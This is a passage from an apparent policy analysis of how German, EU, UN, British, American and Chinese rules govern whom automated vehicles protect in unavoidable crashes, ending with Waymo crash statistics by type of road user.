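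The bill also affects who makes the decision. Each vehicle has a technical supervisor who can remotely switch off its self-driving function and approve certain manoeuvres. If the supervisor's manoeuvre would endanger anyone in traffic or nearby, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself into a safe state instead. The supervisor therefore cannot order it to hit one person to save another. The government also did not expect private citizens to own these vehicles in the foreseeable future. It expected most to belong to companies or public transport operators, so legislators had little reason to consider a setting for individual owners.

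Parliament added the vehicle's occupants to the definition of the safe state, known as a minimal risk condition. The bill had described it as a state that gives the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties. The Act's definition, as quoted in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022), names all three groups without ranking them.

In June 2022 the government added a more specific rule by ordinance. If a vehicle can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people, it must not give those people's protection less weight. Kirchmair says people call this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to the company representative who had promised to put occupants first. The rule forbids a policy of always saving the passenger, but it doesn't require the car to sacrifice the passenger, and a car that gave everyone equal weight would comply.

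Officials may find these requirements hard to enforce. The manufacturer must declare that its vehicle complies with section 1e. The German government intended this declaration to be enough for a transitional period wherever the Federal Motor Transport Authority could not yet test a technical requirement. The ordinance, as reproduced on the German traffic law website Verkehrslexikon, also requires the manufacturer to write a catalogue of test scenarios. The manufacturer could comply while including few dilemmas, since they are rare and awkward to publicise.

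The bill requires vehicles to store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, including the vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and software version. The list does not include the alternatives the software considered or how it classified the people nearby. With this data, investigators could establish that a car swerved towards an elderly man, but they would have to examine the software itself to find out whether his age played any part.

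### European requirements

The European Commission also asked experts for advice, and their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, appeared in September 2020. According to Kirchmair, the experts thought a car might have difficulty recognising when to switch from ordinary risk reduction to a special program for dilemmas. They did not offer a solution for every dilemma and, unlike the German commission, wanted the public to help find answers.

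*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets binding requirements for the type approval of fully automated vehicles that serve a defined area, travel a fixed route or park themselves. Its second annex covers how they must drive. A manufacturer has to show that the vehicle does not increase the overall risk to occupants and other road users compared with a manually driven one. This resembles the German ethics commission's positive balance of risks, although rule 2 calls for an improvement and the regulation only rules out an increase.

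Three points in the annex cover how a vehicle allocates harm in an emergency. Point 2.1.1.1 bans weighing personal characteristics when the vehicle cannot avoid putting one human life or another at risk. Under point 2.1.1.2, the vehicle may not give protecting people outside it a lower priority than protecting people inside. Under point 2.1.2, its strategy for avoiding or softening collisions should take road users' vulnerability into account.

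The first and last of these points can conflict. A manufacturer can allow for a cyclist being more vulnerable than someone in a car without considering anyone's age or health, but wheelchair users are a harder case. The regulation lists them among the road users a vehicle must detect, and they are clearly vulnerable, but a wheelchair also reveals something about a person's physical condition. Goodall's motorcyclists raise a similar problem. If a helmet makes a rider less vulnerable, software that followed point 2.1.2 might hit a rider with a helmet rather than one without. The regulation does not define personal characteristics, so a manufacturer cannot be sure whether a helmet is one.

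The ban on weighing personal characteristics appears under the heading for emergencies, so it probably does not stop a car from slowing down more for children than for adults in ordinary traffic, which most people would want a car to do. For ordinary driving, the annex requires the car to keep appropriate distances, anticipate the movements of vulnerable road users and give human life the highest priority. It gives no figures for dividing small risks among road users, which leaves those choices largely to the manufacturer.

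The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. It revised several definitions and added an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, but left the second annex's three points on allocating harm unchanged. Cars in this mode may drive no faster than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path, which would be impossible on a motorway. The German ethics commission's rule 5 had recommended much the same approach, since a slow car in a limited area should hardly ever have to choose between victims.

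### Five cases under three texts

The table shows how the 2017 rules, the 2021 Act and the EU regulation apply to five choices. "No rule" means the text contains no specific instruction for the case, although general duties to reduce harm or risk still apply.

| Choice | 2017 ethics rules | 2021 Act | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person or five | No sacrificing one for five; members disagreed about cases where all six are already in danger | No rule | No rule |
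| Child or adult | Age may not count | Age may not count | Age may not count |
| Passenger or pedestrian | No duty to sacrifice the passenger, but the passenger may not sacrifice an uninvolved person | No rule; the 2022 ordinance forbids ranking the pedestrian lower | The pedestrian may not rank lower |
| Bystander or participant in traffic | The participant may not sacrifice the bystander | No rule | No rule |
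| Person or animal | Protect the person | Protect the person | Protect the person's life |

The texts agree on age and largely agree on animals, differing slightly when a person faces only a minor injury. Rule 7 covers any personal injury, so it would have a car hit a deer if braking hard would bruise a passenger. The EU regulation gives the highest priority to human life, and its points on emergencies have no separate provision on animals.

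The ban on using age does not determine who survives. A car that ignores age could still kill a child rather than an adult, and its manufacturer would have complied with the law.

The lack of a rule on numbers gives manufacturers even more discretion. Suppose one manufacturer seeking approval in Germany programs its cars to stay in their lane when the brakes fail, even with five people ahead, while another programs them to swerve if that would hit only one person. The first can argue that a car must not sacrifice a bystander, and the second that section 1e requires it to reduce harm. Neither has used a personal characteristic or put its passengers first, so both could plausibly comply. People on the same street would then be subject to different rules depending on which company made the car.

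### Where the rules differ from public preferences

The clearest conflict with surveys concerns age. Moral Machine respondents preferred to spare the young, but all three texts forbid a car to act on that preference. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the Moral Machine offered no equal-treatment option. The ban's unpopularity alone is also a weak objection, because the ban protects older people from a majority that might otherwise vote to endanger them, which is an ordinary purpose of constitutional rights.

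The commission's position on weighing numbers of lives is harder to reconcile with the broad public support for saving more people. The commission might allow a car to keep further from a fuller vehicle, as the Germans in Krügel and Uhl's survey preferred, provided this general programming made everyone safer. It would not allow a car to kill one person to save five. But a law that always required cars to save the larger group would also override many people's views, since most Swedish respondents departed from that rule at least once.

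Kirchmair thinks the survey results are a reason to question the strict German interpretation of human dignity, partly because the cars need public acceptance, but he does not think surveys should decide the matter. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people can approve of a rule without wanting to buy a car that follows it.

The EU regulation rules out putting passengers first, which was the more popular of the two options in Pew Research Center's American survey. It appears to permit, but not require, sacrificing passengers, which most choices in the Swedish survey favoured. Neither survey shows whether Europeans as a whole would support the rule.

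The commission could not have used the Moral Machine results, which appeared a year after its report. The report's bibliography includes the 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, but the commission did not try to derive its rules from public opinion. Much more survey evidence was available by 2021, but the German government cited the constitution and the commission instead in its reasons for the accident-avoidance rules.

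### Critics of the rules and the case for restraint

Kirchmair mainly objects that the legislature left life-and-death decisions to companies. He argues from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life. If a state requires cars to save the larger group, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller one. If it forbids this, it lets more people die. If it makes no rule, manufacturers decide. Kirchmair concludes that the state has to justify whichever option it chooses, and that its duty to protect life may favour saving the larger group, even when someone in the smaller group is almost certain to die.

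The first part of this argument is convincing, because a missing rule also has consequences, but the second is less secure. Article 2 allows the state to use lethal force only for a few purposes, such as defending people against unlawful violence, and none of them fits a traffic accident. Kirchmair accepts that the article probably neither requires nor forbids cars to save the larger group, and that only a court ruling will settle the question. He also notes that Austria's constitution has no explicit guarantee of human dignity like Germany's, and that Austrian lawyers disagree about whether offsetting lives would be lawful there. The 2006 judgment therefore cannot simply supply a rule for all of Europe.

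The commission's best defence is that cars cannot reliably predict the results of a crash. In 2017 it wrote that no system had all the information it would need to compare the results of different collisions. Kirchmair replies that software may be able to count the people in danger long before it can predict their injuries. But a sensible rule on numbers would need estimates of injury too, because counting alone could lead to bad decisions. If a car must hit either a bus with five people on board or a lone cyclist, hitting the bus might kill nobody, while hitting the cyclist would probably be fatal.

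Kirchmair also criticises how the commission used older legal cases. In 1951 the German jurist Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. The commission treated this as the legal version of the trolley problem. Kirchmair objects that Welzel, like Kohler, was only asking whether to punish one person after the event. The commission had made a very similar point in rule 8, so the objection weakens the commission's explanation more than its rules.

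Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics who served on the commission, later assessed the Act with Kriebitz and another colleague. They criticised it for leaving too much open and found its provisions on unavoidable accidents less detailed than the 2017 rules. For example, they asked whether obeying traffic law counts as a personal characteristic. If it does, a car must treat a jaywalker and a lawful pedestrian alike. If it does not, a manufacturer could program the car to hit the jaywalker. Public opinion would not settle the question, since respondents in the Swedish survey were divided over jaywalkers.

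Kriebitz and colleagues think the Act plausibly follows the commission and the constitutional court in rejecting the offsetting of lives, but they want the law to say so clearly. Like Kirchmair, they believe public authorities rather than companies should decide whether the number of lives at stake may count.

They also partly defend the legislature. In their view, the Act is a cautious first step that allows a limited number of vehicles into designated areas, and parliament will have to revise it before private owners can use the technology widely. The government's bill also planned an evaluation after the end of 2023. Leaving a question open for a few years does limited harm while there are few vehicles and dilemmas are rare. The defence weakens as fleets grow, because manufacturers will have settled on their own answers, and a legislature that wants a different one will have to order changes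 to cars already on the road.

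## Regional variation: international, national and state rules

German and EU law forbid certain reasons for choosing between people but don't settle whether a car may kill one person to save five. Countries could each set their own rule on this, and a federal country could let each of its states decide. Regional variation would let more people live under a rule they agree with, but only if opinion differs between regions. A person's protection would also change when they crossed a border.

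### Why regions might decide for themselves

One argument for national rules is self-government. A Japanese voter can help remove a Japanese government that writes a bad rule, but has no such power over an international committee in Geneva. When informed people disagree in good faith, many will find it easier to accept being outvoted by their fellow citizens than by a foreign majority.

This argument doesn't settle how small a region should be, since a city could claim the same right against its national parliament. New York might have reason to claim it. Voters polled there seemed keener to protect pedestrians than Americans polled nationally, although the two polls asked different questions. But many people who drive in New York live elsewhere and cannot vote there.

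Regional rules might also fit local values better. Suppose a country has two regions with ten million people each, and each person wants cars to protect either pedestrians or passengers. The table shows how many people get the rule they prefer if legislators always follow the majority.

| Support for protecting pedestrians | One national rule | Separate regional rules |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in the north, 60% in the south | 14 million | 14 million |
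| 60% in the north, 40% in the south | 10 million | 12 million |
| 90% in the north, 30% in the south | 12 million | 16 million |

Separate rules make no difference in the first row, because both regions would choose to protect pedestrians anyway. They help only where the regions' majorities disagree. The Moral Machine's country clusters differ mostly in how strongly people hold a preference, so regional rules would probably satisfy few additional people except where the clusters' preferences conflict.

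Regions with different rules could also learn from one another, but comparing them would be much more useful for rules that distribute everyday risk than for rules about dilemma situations such as brake failure. If one region's dilemma rule led to four deaths a year and another's to six, the difference could easily be due to chance, and researchers would need about ten years of records to be reasonably confident that the rates differed. If the regions instead required cars to leave different distances beside cyclists, and had 400 and 600 minor collisions a year, about five weeks of records would be enough. Researchers would still have to allow for differences in roads, weather and the number of cyclists.

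### Why a common rule might be better

Regional rules reduce the number of people who are outvoted, but they also create new local minorities. In the table's last row, three million southerners want cars to protect pedestrians. They would get their way under a national rule but not under a regional one. They could move north, but hardly anyone chooses where to live based on such rules.

Visitors have no vote, which could tempt a region to write rules that endanger them. A region whose motorway carries mostly foreign traffic could require cars to sacrifice their passengers, few of whom would live there. A seaside resort full of tourists on foot could require cars to put passengers first. Neither rule would mention residence, so a ban on weighing personal characteristics would not prevent them. A national or international minimum standard could, for example by forbidding any region to rank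 people outside the car below those inside it.

Variation also costs money. The Department for Transport favours international standards because they lower the cost of entering a market, make it easier to deploy vehicles across borders and help safety technology spread faster. These arguments support common safety tests more directly than a common harm-allocation rule. Changing a weight in the software is cheap, but the manufacturer would have to test each version and convince each authority that it works. A car could also make a new kind of mistake by applying the wrong country's rule.

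A small country that insisted on its own rule might have to wait longer for automated cars. Suppose a million owners each face a yearly risk of death of 40 in a million in ordinary cars. In automated cars, the risk would be 6 in a million under the common rule and 4 in a million under the rule the country prefers. If insisting on its own rule delayed the cars by a year, 34 more owners would die in that year. The preferred rule would then save 2 lives a year, so it would take 17 years to make up for the delay. A large market is less likely to face such a delay, because manufacturers would lose too many sales by ignoring it.

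The cost also depends on whether a region forbids something or requires it. Bans can differ between regions at little cost. A manufacturer can program every car to ignore age, for example, and comply with German law and the law of any country that has no rule on the subject. But if another country required cars to spare children, no single program could comply with both that rule and Germany's, and manufacturers would have to build different versions.

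### A car that changes its rule at a border

Suppose two neighbouring countries have different rules for a car whose brakes fail with a pedestrian ahead. The northern country requires the car to swerve into a barrier, at some risk to its passenger, while the southern country requires it to stay in its lane. If a woman who lives in the north commutes to the south, her car could follow the rule of the country it is driving in or the country where she registered it.

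If the car keeps its home rule, pedestrians at the same southern crossing get different protection from different cars. If 30 percent of the cars there came from the north, then of every 100 that lost their brakes in front of a pedestrian, 30 would swerve and 70 would not, and the pedestrian could not tell which was coming. Owners could also choose a rule by choosing where to register their cars. A robotaxi company might register its fleet wherever the law best protected its customers, as shipowners register ships under foreign flags to avoid stricter laws.

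Applying the law of the place where the car is driving avoids both problems. Residents and visitors on the southern crossing get the same treatment. The woman's protection changes during her commute, and she may not know this unless the car notifies her. That seems a smaller problem, since she can find out the rule and decide whether to make the trip.

Rules for automated vehicles already include provisions on territory. In September 2026 the UN's expert group on automated vehicles, GRVA, adopted amendments that clarify how a car may activate an automated lane-keeping system in several territories, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal by SAE, an engineering standards body, that manufacturers should take account of the law of the country where a collision happened when they report it.

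A crash could still begin in one country and end in the other. Suppose the woman's brakes fail at 50 kilometres an hour, 30 metres north of the border, and the pedestrian is 20 metres south of it. The car would reach the border in about 2.2 seconds and the pedestrian in 3.6. If it switched rules at the border, it might start to swerve and then steer back into its lane, which could be worse than following either rule throughout. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the car to keep following the rule that applied where it detected the fault. Satellite positioning might be wrong by a few metres, but a car at this speed covers that distance in a fraction of a second, so the error would affect hardly any crashes.

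Traffic rules already distribute risk differently from one country to another. In towns, French law requires drivers to leave at least one metre when they pass a cyclist, and German law requires one and a half. A car that crosses from France into Germany must therefore give each cyclist an extra half metre, which sometimes puts it half a metre closer to oncoming traffic. Few people would say that this difference denies cyclists in France equal protection.

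Some traffic rules only coordinate drivers, such as the choice between driving on the left and on the right, which are equally safe if everyone does the same. Harm-allocation rules and speed limits also affect who gets hurt, even when everyone follows them. Countries that choose different speed limits accept different numbers of deaths in exchange for faster journeys, but they have not directed a vehicle towards an identifiable person on one side of a border and away from that person on the other. The equal protection objection is strongest against rules that would do this, and much weaker against differences in passing distances.

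### The two UN texts

International regulators have so far tried to agree on how manufacturers prove that a vehicle is safe. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are in two texts because governments belong to two different treaties.

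UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's approvals. It suits countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards.

Both require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system and to test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report problems. Overall, the ADS must be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver.

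The January draft of the global regulation had only a general instruction for unavoidable crashes. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, quotes the instruction that when a collision cannot be avoided, the automated driving system (ADS) "shall aim to mitigate its severity".

Two manufacturers could measure severity differently, make opposite choices, and both say that they had aimed to mitigate it. Suppose a car can either hit one person, who would have a 40 percent chance of dying, or hit a group of five, who would each have a 10 percent chance. Hitting the one person would cause 0.4 deaths on average, and hitting the group would cause 0.5. A manufacturer that measured severity by total deaths would have the car hit the one person, while one that measured it by the greatest risk to any individual would have it hit the group.

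The final text probably leaves this open too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes the changes that experts made to Regulation 185 between April and June. Most concern numbering, punctuation and brackets, and the substantive changes concern data recording and what the ADS does when it can no longer drive normally. It describes none of them as a rule on whom to protect. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, another law firm's summary, the ADS must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or for other road users, a requirement that does not rank the two groups.

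### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The Regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT (2026), expects it to enter into force in January 2027, which fits the notice, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had suggested in June that this would take about a month.

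A country can also stay out of the Regulation by giving notice that it disagrees, and a country that supports the Regulation can give notice that it will not apply it from the start. The 1958 agreement therefore allows some regional variation, but mostly by letting countries accept or decline the common rule.

The global regulation is looser still. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the text into national law, and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot. Sidley adds that governments may set stricter rules.

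Mutual recognition could make it harder for a country to add its own harm-allocation rule. If Germany has approved a car under Regulation 185, another party that applies the Regulation is supposed to accept the approval without demanding a redesign. That party could probably still impose its rule through national traffic law, which the automated driving system must obey. Britain has another option because it requires a separate national authorisation after type approval.

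Countries may also interpret the "careful and competent driver" standard differently. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining such a driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British officials have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess learner drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard, taking account of "national specificities". The proposal would not treat any single approach as the best. A regulator could use this flexibility to expect more room for cyclists where careful drivers already give it. The flexibility would help less when brakes fail, because no country has an established custom for choosing between victims.

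The UN forum is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A second phase of work on both regulations begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and draft amendments are due by January 2029. The programme, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, covers remote assistance, data storage and signals to people outside the vehicle, but not who should bear harm.

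Japan wants regulators to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive, and warns that such systems make it hard to see why a vehicle acted as it did. This could affect any future rule, because an authority could test how such a car behaves in simulated dilemmas but might not be able to establish whether someone's age had influenced the choice.

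### Whether animals are road users

The most direct dispute at the UN over whom a vehicle must consider was about animals. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, proposed including animals in Regulation 185's definition of "other road user". Experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving. One of its annexes described their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

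Some experts objected that the definition was critical to the whole text and asked whether a vehicle would have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a July meeting in Brussels, so the version adopted in June did not include the change.

The objection about insects is a reason to limit the definition, not to leave out all animals. British law requires drivers to stop if they injure a dog, horse, sheep or one of several other listed animals, but the list does not include cats or insects. A UN definition could similarly name certain animals, or cover only those above a certain size.

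Supporters then tried to get the same result through the guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would interpret "other road user" as any entity that uses a public road. It distinguishes people who know the traffic rules from sentient beings who cannot be expected to respond predictably, such as children and animals. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that two related proposals would add animals to the examples of driving situations and list animals and children among the objects relevant to safety, including those underneath a vehicle.

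The proposal groups children with animals by how predictably they move, not by how much their lives matter, though the grouping may sound offensive. If a vehicle is designed to allow for a dog running into the road without warning, it should probably allow for a toddler doing the same.

The proposal would matter more in a collision. Suppose a dog runs in front of a car that a motorcyclist is following closely. Braking hard may save the dog but injure the rider. Under the wider definition both would be road users, and an instruction to mitigate severity would not settle which to protect first. German and EU law give human life the highest priority, so the rider comes first when the rider's life is at risk. The UN texts would need a similar statement if they included animals, and most people would support one, since the preference for humans over pets was the strongest in the Moral Machine.

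A common definition would also apply in countries with different animals on their roads, such as stray dogs, cattle or kangaroos, and different views of how people should treat them. Regional variation is easier to defend for animals than in choices between people, because a visitor loses little if a country protects its cattle more carefully than their own does. The guidance could influence how authorities interpret the definition, but only an amendment could change it.

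### Britain's Act and draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 binds manufacturers but contains no rule on who should bear harm. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

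Both aims concern the total amount of harm, so a vehicle could meet them while moving some of the remaining risk from passengers to cyclists. The draft statement of June 2026 goes a little further by including the principle that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The principle limits how unevenly risk may fall, but does not specify what a car should do in a dilemma.

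The statement also has less legal force than the Act. It guides the Secretary of State for Transport and does not set rules that a car must follow. The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to it when authorising vehicles and must use it to assess the fleet's performance each year. A minister could therefore depart from a principle in a particular case, with good reasons.

The history of the standard shows how Parliament dealt with public disagreement. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions recommended that a minister set the standard.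 When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Respondents to such consultations choose to take part, so the figures do not represent the public.

The department also wants manufacturers to design vehicles for "the specificities of the territory in which they operate". This principle allows regional variation within an international system. It could cover road signs, narrow lanes or local habits of giving way, but nothing suggests that it extends to different moral choices in different parts of the country.

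Government advisers had recommended more detailed oversight. *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, proposed that each developer write a "Safe and Ethical Operational Concept", containing high-level principles governing the vehicle's behaviour, and publish a summary. Developers would also have to let independent experts examine how their vehicles distributed risk. A committee of experts and ordinary citizens would advise regulators on ethical questions.

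Publishing the principles would let pedestrians find out which rule each company had chosen, though manufacturers could still follow different rules. The recommendations were advisory. Some respondents to the department's 2025 call for evidence suggested that automated vehicles should make decisions in a transparent, risk-based way. The department listed this among the behaviours specific to automated vehicles, but its two principles for such vehicles concern the limits of their authorisation and the territory they drive in.

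### The United States

In 2016, the US road safety agency NHTSA issued a voluntary policy on automated vehicles that included ethical considerations among 15 areas it asked developers to address. The agency noted that safety, mobility and obeying the law can conflict, and recommended that developers work out how to resolve such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. It did not prescribe an outcome. In 2017, NHTSA replaced the policy with shorter guidance that left ethics out.

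NHTSA has not returned to the subject. In July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance and listed 15 possible chapters, including work zones, remote assistance, crashworthiness and what a vehicle should do after a crash. None covers ethics or the distribution of risk, though the public can propose such a chapter until comments close on 31 July 2027. When the agency sought views on the draft global regulation earlier in 2026, it asked about technical merit, conflicts with American standards, effects on innovation, and data.

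American law makes a binding federal rule on harm allocation difficult to write. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which Congress requires to be specific and objective. A laboratory can measure how quickly a car stops, but an objective test for whether a car divides risk fairly would be much harder to write. A regulator could still specify the passing distance for a cyclist or ban age as an input. Sidley says the UN's global regulation, with its flexible safety case, is less prescriptive than a typical federal standard, and thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn it into American regulations.

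US states have traditionally regulated drivers and traffic, while the federal government regulates how vehicles are built. An automated driving system (ADS) falls under both because it is vehicle equipment that also drives. California requires companies to obtain state permits before they operate driverless vehicles, while several other states require much less. State rules differ on permission, insurance and responsibility for traffic offences, but no state appears to have specified whom a vehicle should protect in an unavoidable crash.

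One of NHTSA's proposed chapters covers how vehicles should obey different jurisdictions' laws, which suggests that the agency expects state traffic rules to keep varying. Congress may reduce that variation. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, is meant to replace state-by-state rules for automated vehicles with a clearer federal framework. If Congress ended states' power over how vehicles behave without setting a federal rule on harm, manufacturers would still decide how their vehicles handle it, and state voters would lose a way to change those decisions.

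### China, Japan and the voluntary international standard

China's representative told the UN expert group in January 2026 that the Chinese regulation drew on the draft global regulation and added provisions to suit the national system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation, a mandatory standard called GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

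According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard requires a vehicle that can no longer drive normally to be able to change lanes, minimise safety risks and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes this unsafe, it may stop in its own lane. The summary mentions no rule for choosing between people, but these requirements still affect who is put at risk. A car that crosses two lanes to reach the roadside endangers the drivers it cuts across, while one that stops in its lane endangers its passengers and anyone approaching from behind.

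China published ethics guidance for driving automation in 2025, separate from the mandatory standard that sets the conditions for selling a car. The guidance is advice to developers, so even a clear recommendation about whom to protect would not by itself be one of those conditions.

Japan has worked mainly through the UN, where it helped lead the negotiations. A transport ministry summary, *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準* (MLIT, 2026), credits Japan with proposing the standard of a competent and careful human driver. The summary lists obeying traffic rules, avoiding collisions and stopping safely after a fault among the main requirements, but gives no order of priority among the people at risk.

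Manufacturers in any country can follow ISO 39003, a voluntary 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization on ethical considerations in autonomous vehicle safety. It gives guidance on which ethical issues designers should consider but does not recommend what the vehicle should decide, so two companies could both follow it and program opposite responses to failed brakes.

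### What explains the differences

The table compares these texts with German and EU law. "None reported" means that official summaries and published analyses mention no rule on whom to protect.

| Text | Rule on who should bear harm | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | None reported | Binding on parties that apply it, once adopted |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | None reported; the draft required mitigating severity | Parties consider it for national law |
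| Britain's 2024 Act | None | Binding |
| Britain's draft principles | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group | Ministers must have particular regard to the final version |
| US policy of 2016 | None; asked developers to consider ethics | Voluntary, since replaced |
| US guidance under revision | None proposed | Voluntary |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | None reported | Binding on new types from July 2027 |
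| ISO 39003 | None; covers the design process | Voluntary |
| German and EU law | Forbids weighing personal characteristics or ranking people outside below occupants | Binding |

Countries whose citizens gave similar answers in the Moral Machine do not always have similar laws, so public values may not explain these differences. The United States and Germany both belong to its Western cluster, yet Germany has a binding ban on weighing personal characteristics and the United States has no federal rule. Japan belongs to the Eastern cluster, yet it promoted the same safety standard that Britain put into law. The comparison is limited because Moral Machine participants answered questions about dilemmas, which most of these texts do not cover, and the fact that two countries' texts both omit dilemmas is weak evidence about what their citizens think.

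Legal tradition explains more of the regional variation. Germany's rules draw on its constitution's protection of human dignity. Britain took its standard from the criminal law, which has long compared drivers accused of carelessness with a competent and careful driver. The American preference for objective tests and self-certification leaves little room for a general duty of fairness. These traditions embody values too, and a constitution may be a more reliable guide to what people care about than an online game. But earlier generations wrote those values into law for other purposes, so the values can differ from what people now want cars to do.

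Industrial policy helps explain why governments have agreed on so much else. The US Department of Transportation describes its work on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate". Japan's ministry expects the UN rules to help Japanese carmakers develop vehicles efficiently. British officials cited an estimate that the UK market for connected and automated vehicles could be worth £41.7 billion by 2035, and the Department for Transport rejected a higher safety standard partly because it could delay deployment. All three governments gain from common tests that let companies sell the same vehicle in many countries. A rule on who should bear harm would be harder to agree on and would do little for exports.

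Public opinion has had some influence. British officials used workshops to help explain and defend their safety standard, and the principle about groups of road users addresses a concern about fairness. But no government appears to have chosen a harm-allocation rule because its citizens held different moral views from people elsewhere. The differences between today's laws are therefore weak evidence that regional variation fits local values. To argue that it does, a legislature would first need evidence that its informed citizens disagree with people in neighbouring jurisdictions about the same clearly described choice.

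## How automated vehicles on the road distribute risk

Existing laws leave manufacturers wide freedom to decide whom their vehicles protect, so it helps to look at how the vehicles have driven. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough about how far their driverless cars travel. The records show which road users have gained from automation, but much less about the rules inside the software.

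### Crashes by type of road user

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on ordinary streets in the same areas. It bases the comparison on police records and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injuries, it also adjusts for the roughly one in three crashes that people never report.

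| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All crashes | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

These reductions are large, but the order of the three groups means little. Even if chance were the only source of error in Waymo's counts, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 97 percent for pedestrians and from 63 to 92 percent for motorcyclists. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had reported 84 percent for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

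Waymo gives no separate injury rate for its passengers. Federal crash reports record the worst injury in a crash but not how many people were hurt, so no one can calculate a rate per person from them. The nearest substitute is how often airbags deploy. Compared with the human benchmark, crashes that deployed an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95 percent less frequent, and those that deployed one in any vehicle were 82 percent less frequent.

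Subtracting one rate from the other gives the rate of crashes in which airbags went off only in another vehicle. Human drivers would have had about 0.55 such crashes per million miles and Waymo had about 0.24, a reduction of a little over half. People inside a Waymo therefore seem to have gained more than people in the vehicles it collides with.

This doesn't mean that Waymo moved risk from its passengers to other drivers. In a rear-end collision, the front airbags usually go off in the car behind, and automated cars are rarely the car behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious rear-end crashes involving automated cars from all American operators between 2021 and 2024. The automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Abrupt braking by automated cars could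 explain some of this difference, although Jang found no sign of it in how often they were stationary when hit.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

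IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, since many reported crashes injure nobody. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted for its concentration in busy districts, where human drivers crash more often.

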